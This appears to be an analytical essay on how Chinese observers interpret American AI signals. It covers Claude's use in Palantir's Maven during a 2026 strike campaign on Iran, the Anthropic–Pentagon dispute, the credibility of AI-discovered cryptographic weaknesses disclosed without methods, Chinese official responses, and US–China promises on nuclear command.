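The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Some Americans argued that limits on chip exports had failed. Others argued that DeepSeek would have done even better without the limits and that Washington should tighten them. Anyone in Beijing following the argument could see how easily one commercial release had shaken American confidence.

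### Claude in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

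A weaker state could not have faked the bomb damage, but foreign observers couldn't tell how much of it to credit to AI. The Americans had studied Iranian targets for years, and the strikes of June 2025 had already damaged Iran's air defences. If Central Command's staff could have prepared 800 of that day's 1,000 targets without AI, the software added a fifth of the total; if they could have prepared only 200, it added four-fifths. Observers would have seen the same strikes in either case, so Chinese analysts may overrate or underrate the software without ever finding out. The campaign also used up missiles that take years to replace, so an observer in Beijing could reasonably conclude that American forces had become better at choosing targets but had fewer missiles left.

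The day before the bombing began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon said it would declare the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. Central Command kept using Claude because the order allowed months to phase it out.

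Nobody meant this quarrel as a message to Beijing, and it can be read in more than one way. A government that punishes one of its best AI developers just before a war looks disorganised. But a command that keeps using a forbidden model in combat presumably finds it useful, and that is better evidence of the model's value than advertising. Anthropic's restraint was believable because the company risked a contract worth up to $200 million to keep its limits. But only one company was showing that restraint, and the administration's reaction suggested that Washington would not let a supplier impose such limits. The quarrel was also a poor guide to what came next, because by the end of the year Anthropic and the government were working out together what to disclose about flaws in the codes that protect the internet.

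### A discovery without a method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used on the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the flaws lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed, but pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said the flaws do not affect the American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

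This was the last of several announcements that many people ran together:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic | Attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES, with details |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies | That AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in use, with no details |
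| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | That the discovery was new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | That they had made the discoveries |

Outsiders could check at least some of the July work, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described openly. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result, a speed-up, is harder to check. A computer can verify a proof of it, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

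The few sentences published about the December discovery contained nothing that a foreign reader could check. A government that had discovered nothing could have published the same text, so the reader would have to judge the claim by who made it, what they did about it and who backed them up.

#### What makes the claim believable

Both companies said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and their critical systems sooner. The change is expensive and disruptive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they would have had to make it anyway. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the Trump administration had already told agencies in June to protect their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031 and to finish the rest by 2035. Adam Segal notes in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really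 Means* that many operators had probably put off the change because the threat seemed abstract. An agency that wanted them to hurry therefore had a reason to make the danger sound close.

The British confirmation is harder to explain away. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He would not name the algorithms, but he staked his agency's reputation on a mathematical claim that other researchers may one day be able to test.

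How much Britain's confirmation should persuade a sceptic depends on how independent Britain is. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks the American claim is 50 percent likely to be true, and that Britain would confirm a true claim 90 percent of the time. If Britain checks the mathematics itself and would back a false claim only 10 percent of the time, its confirmation raises the analyst's estimate to 90 percent. If Britain would back a false American claim 60 percent of the time out of loyalty, the estimate rises only to 60 percent. Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and he referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. A Chinese analyst's estimate would therefore probably fall between 60 and 90 percent.

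Other support was weaker than it seemed. On 2 December, eight American technology companies backed the government's advice to upgrade encryption, but this did not confirm a flaw. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Most academic cryptographers stayed quiet. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that much of the field distrusts the NSA. An endorsement from academic cryptographers would have persuaded sceptics more than one from a close ally, because they have less reason to please Washington.

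The NSA also rarely issues such warnings. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who was "fairly surprised" to see one. This rarity makes the agency's warning more informative than those that officials give routinely at budget hearings.

Unlike drones or targeting systems, cryptography offers a way to prove a secret capability. A neutral mathematician could create a new key pair and publish only the public key. If the discoverers could then sign a message the mathematician chose, they would prove that they can break the scheme without revealing their method. But the test would reveal which algorithm is weak, and others would start attacking it.

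The test would also fail if the weakness is real but the attack is still too slow to run. In a hypothetical case, an improvement that cuts an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^100 makes it about 268 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. Cryptographers would call that a serious flaw, but no one could demonstrate it. Whitehouse's assurances are consistent with either possibility. He saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and left Britain's 2030 target for the most important systems unchanged, though he insisted that the target was not optional.

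#### What it cost to speak

The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it gave up part of the secret's value when it told the world to upgrade. Its guidance also gave away hints by telling operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods the government has not approved, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies rely on, and by suggesting larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin stress that the guidance does not say these methods are broken, but foreign codebreakers will study the list anyway.

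Researchers who know that a flaw exists have more reason to spend computing time looking for it, and Chinese models may be able to help them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a test of 119 proposals for new Chinese data security standards. Researchers in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings in two months. Chinese models helped with 63 of these, 25 of them critical, and Z.AI supplied the model for 56 of the 63. Z.AI is the name used abroad by Zhipu, the developer visited by people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit. The proposals were experimental designs, and finding errors in them is probably easier than breaking an algorithm that has survived decades of attacks. Still, a capability that a rival may soon find for itself is a good candidate for disclosure, since its owner would lose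 the advantage anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point when they noted that other countries have AI laboratories too.

The stated aim was to protect users, not to frighten Beijing. But in their joint statement of 2 December, on the NSA website, the agencies begin by declaring that the United States "has long led the world" in advanced technology. Whatever the intent, a foreign government will notice that American companies hold unreleased models that can find such flaws, and that the US government learned of the results first.

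#### The response so far

Chinese and Russian media mostly relayed the American and British warnings, and neither government seems to have replied in public by 5 December. CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster, and 北京日报's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), from the Beijing Daily, reported the news. 凤凰网's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026), from the news site Phoenix, noted that the NSA had called the threat "significant" in one statement, while a second statement the same day played down the immediate danger. In Russia, Antipov's *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом* (2026) reported the British confirmation. All these reports appeared within three days of the first warning, and the Chinese findings about Chinese standards came out before it, so none of them answers the companies' joint statement.

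Beijing would probably stay silent whether or not it was alarmed. China has its own national algorithms, and at least one, SM2, uses the same broad kind of mathematics as some Western systems. Because the Americans named no algorithms, Chinese officials can't tell whether theirs are affected. If they are worried, they may choose new standards sooner or order ministries to replace old equipment, and outsiders might see signs of this in purchasing records in 2027.

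Investors responded faster, and Bitcoin fell to a two-year low on 3 December, although nobody had said that its cryptography was broken. Segal complains that many people read far too much into the warnings. If traders with money at stake made that mistake within a day, a general staff might make it too.

This could make a Chinese attack on Taiwan either less or more likely. Chinese commanders who suspect that the Americans can read their orders would have less hope of a surprise attack. But they might also fear that American AI will find something worse next year, which could make waiting look dangerous. Both effects may be small because the joint statement concerns internet cryptography, not military ciphers.

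### Warnings that foreigners also hear

Companies had drawn Beijing's attention before December by announcing products. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that China praised open AI in public but privately feared Mythos, a closed American model it could not use. The following month Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). A spy chief has his own reasons to describe new dangers, but this is still some of the clearest public evidence that a senior Chinese official takes American AI seriously, and it followed a commercial launch rather than a Pentagon display.

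American warnings of a lag also reach Beijing. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and that Washington should keep restricting chip sales. The next day Trump said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the essay on Monday, two days after it was published, by condemning "fearmongering" and "vicious competition".

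Beijing mostly took American warnings about AI as a plan to hold China back and, at least in public, paid less attention to the possibility that the United States might fall behind. That makes sense, since people who want money or export controls will warn of a lag whether or not one exists. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that the United States is behind in military AI. If American officials would warn of a lag 95 percent of the time when it is behind and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise that estimate only to about 34 percent.

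Specific complaints are more informative than general talk of losing a race, and they seem more likely to embolden a rival. When Emil Michael complained that the Pentagon made too little use of AI, he described a weakness that Chinese planners could compare with other evidence, such as Replicator's missed target. But American officials can hardly stop making such complaints, because Congress needs to know about failures before it can pay to fix them.

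### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required almost nothing of either country and included no inspections. Neither can look inside the other's nuclear command system to check compliance. Biden also had only about two months left in office.

Even a purely verbal promise has some value when neither side has much to gain by breaking it. Fearon's argument that rivals learn nothing from talk applies where each would gain from lying. Here, both governments have good reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, and the caution about human command in the *PLA Daily* suggests that Chinese officers are sincere. The promise would be more doubtful if fear of a disarming strike tempted one side to build something like the Soviet "dead hand".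 The promise also leaves out the uses of AI most likely to cause that fear, such as finding submarines, tracking mobile launchers and judging whether a radar signal is an incoming missile.

Before Trump and Xi's planned meeting on 24 September 2026, Castillo and Chan reported that the two leaders were expected to discuss AI governance. Chen had called for faster work on preventing AI risks, and the foreign ministry said that all parties should cooperate. Such statements are as easy to make as the one in Lima, and Trump's remark about winning makes American ones harder to believe, because a president who thinks the winner of the AI race takes everything has an obvious reason to break a promise that slows him down. A narrower agreement, such as a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, might be easier to trust because each side would notice at least some violations in its own networks.
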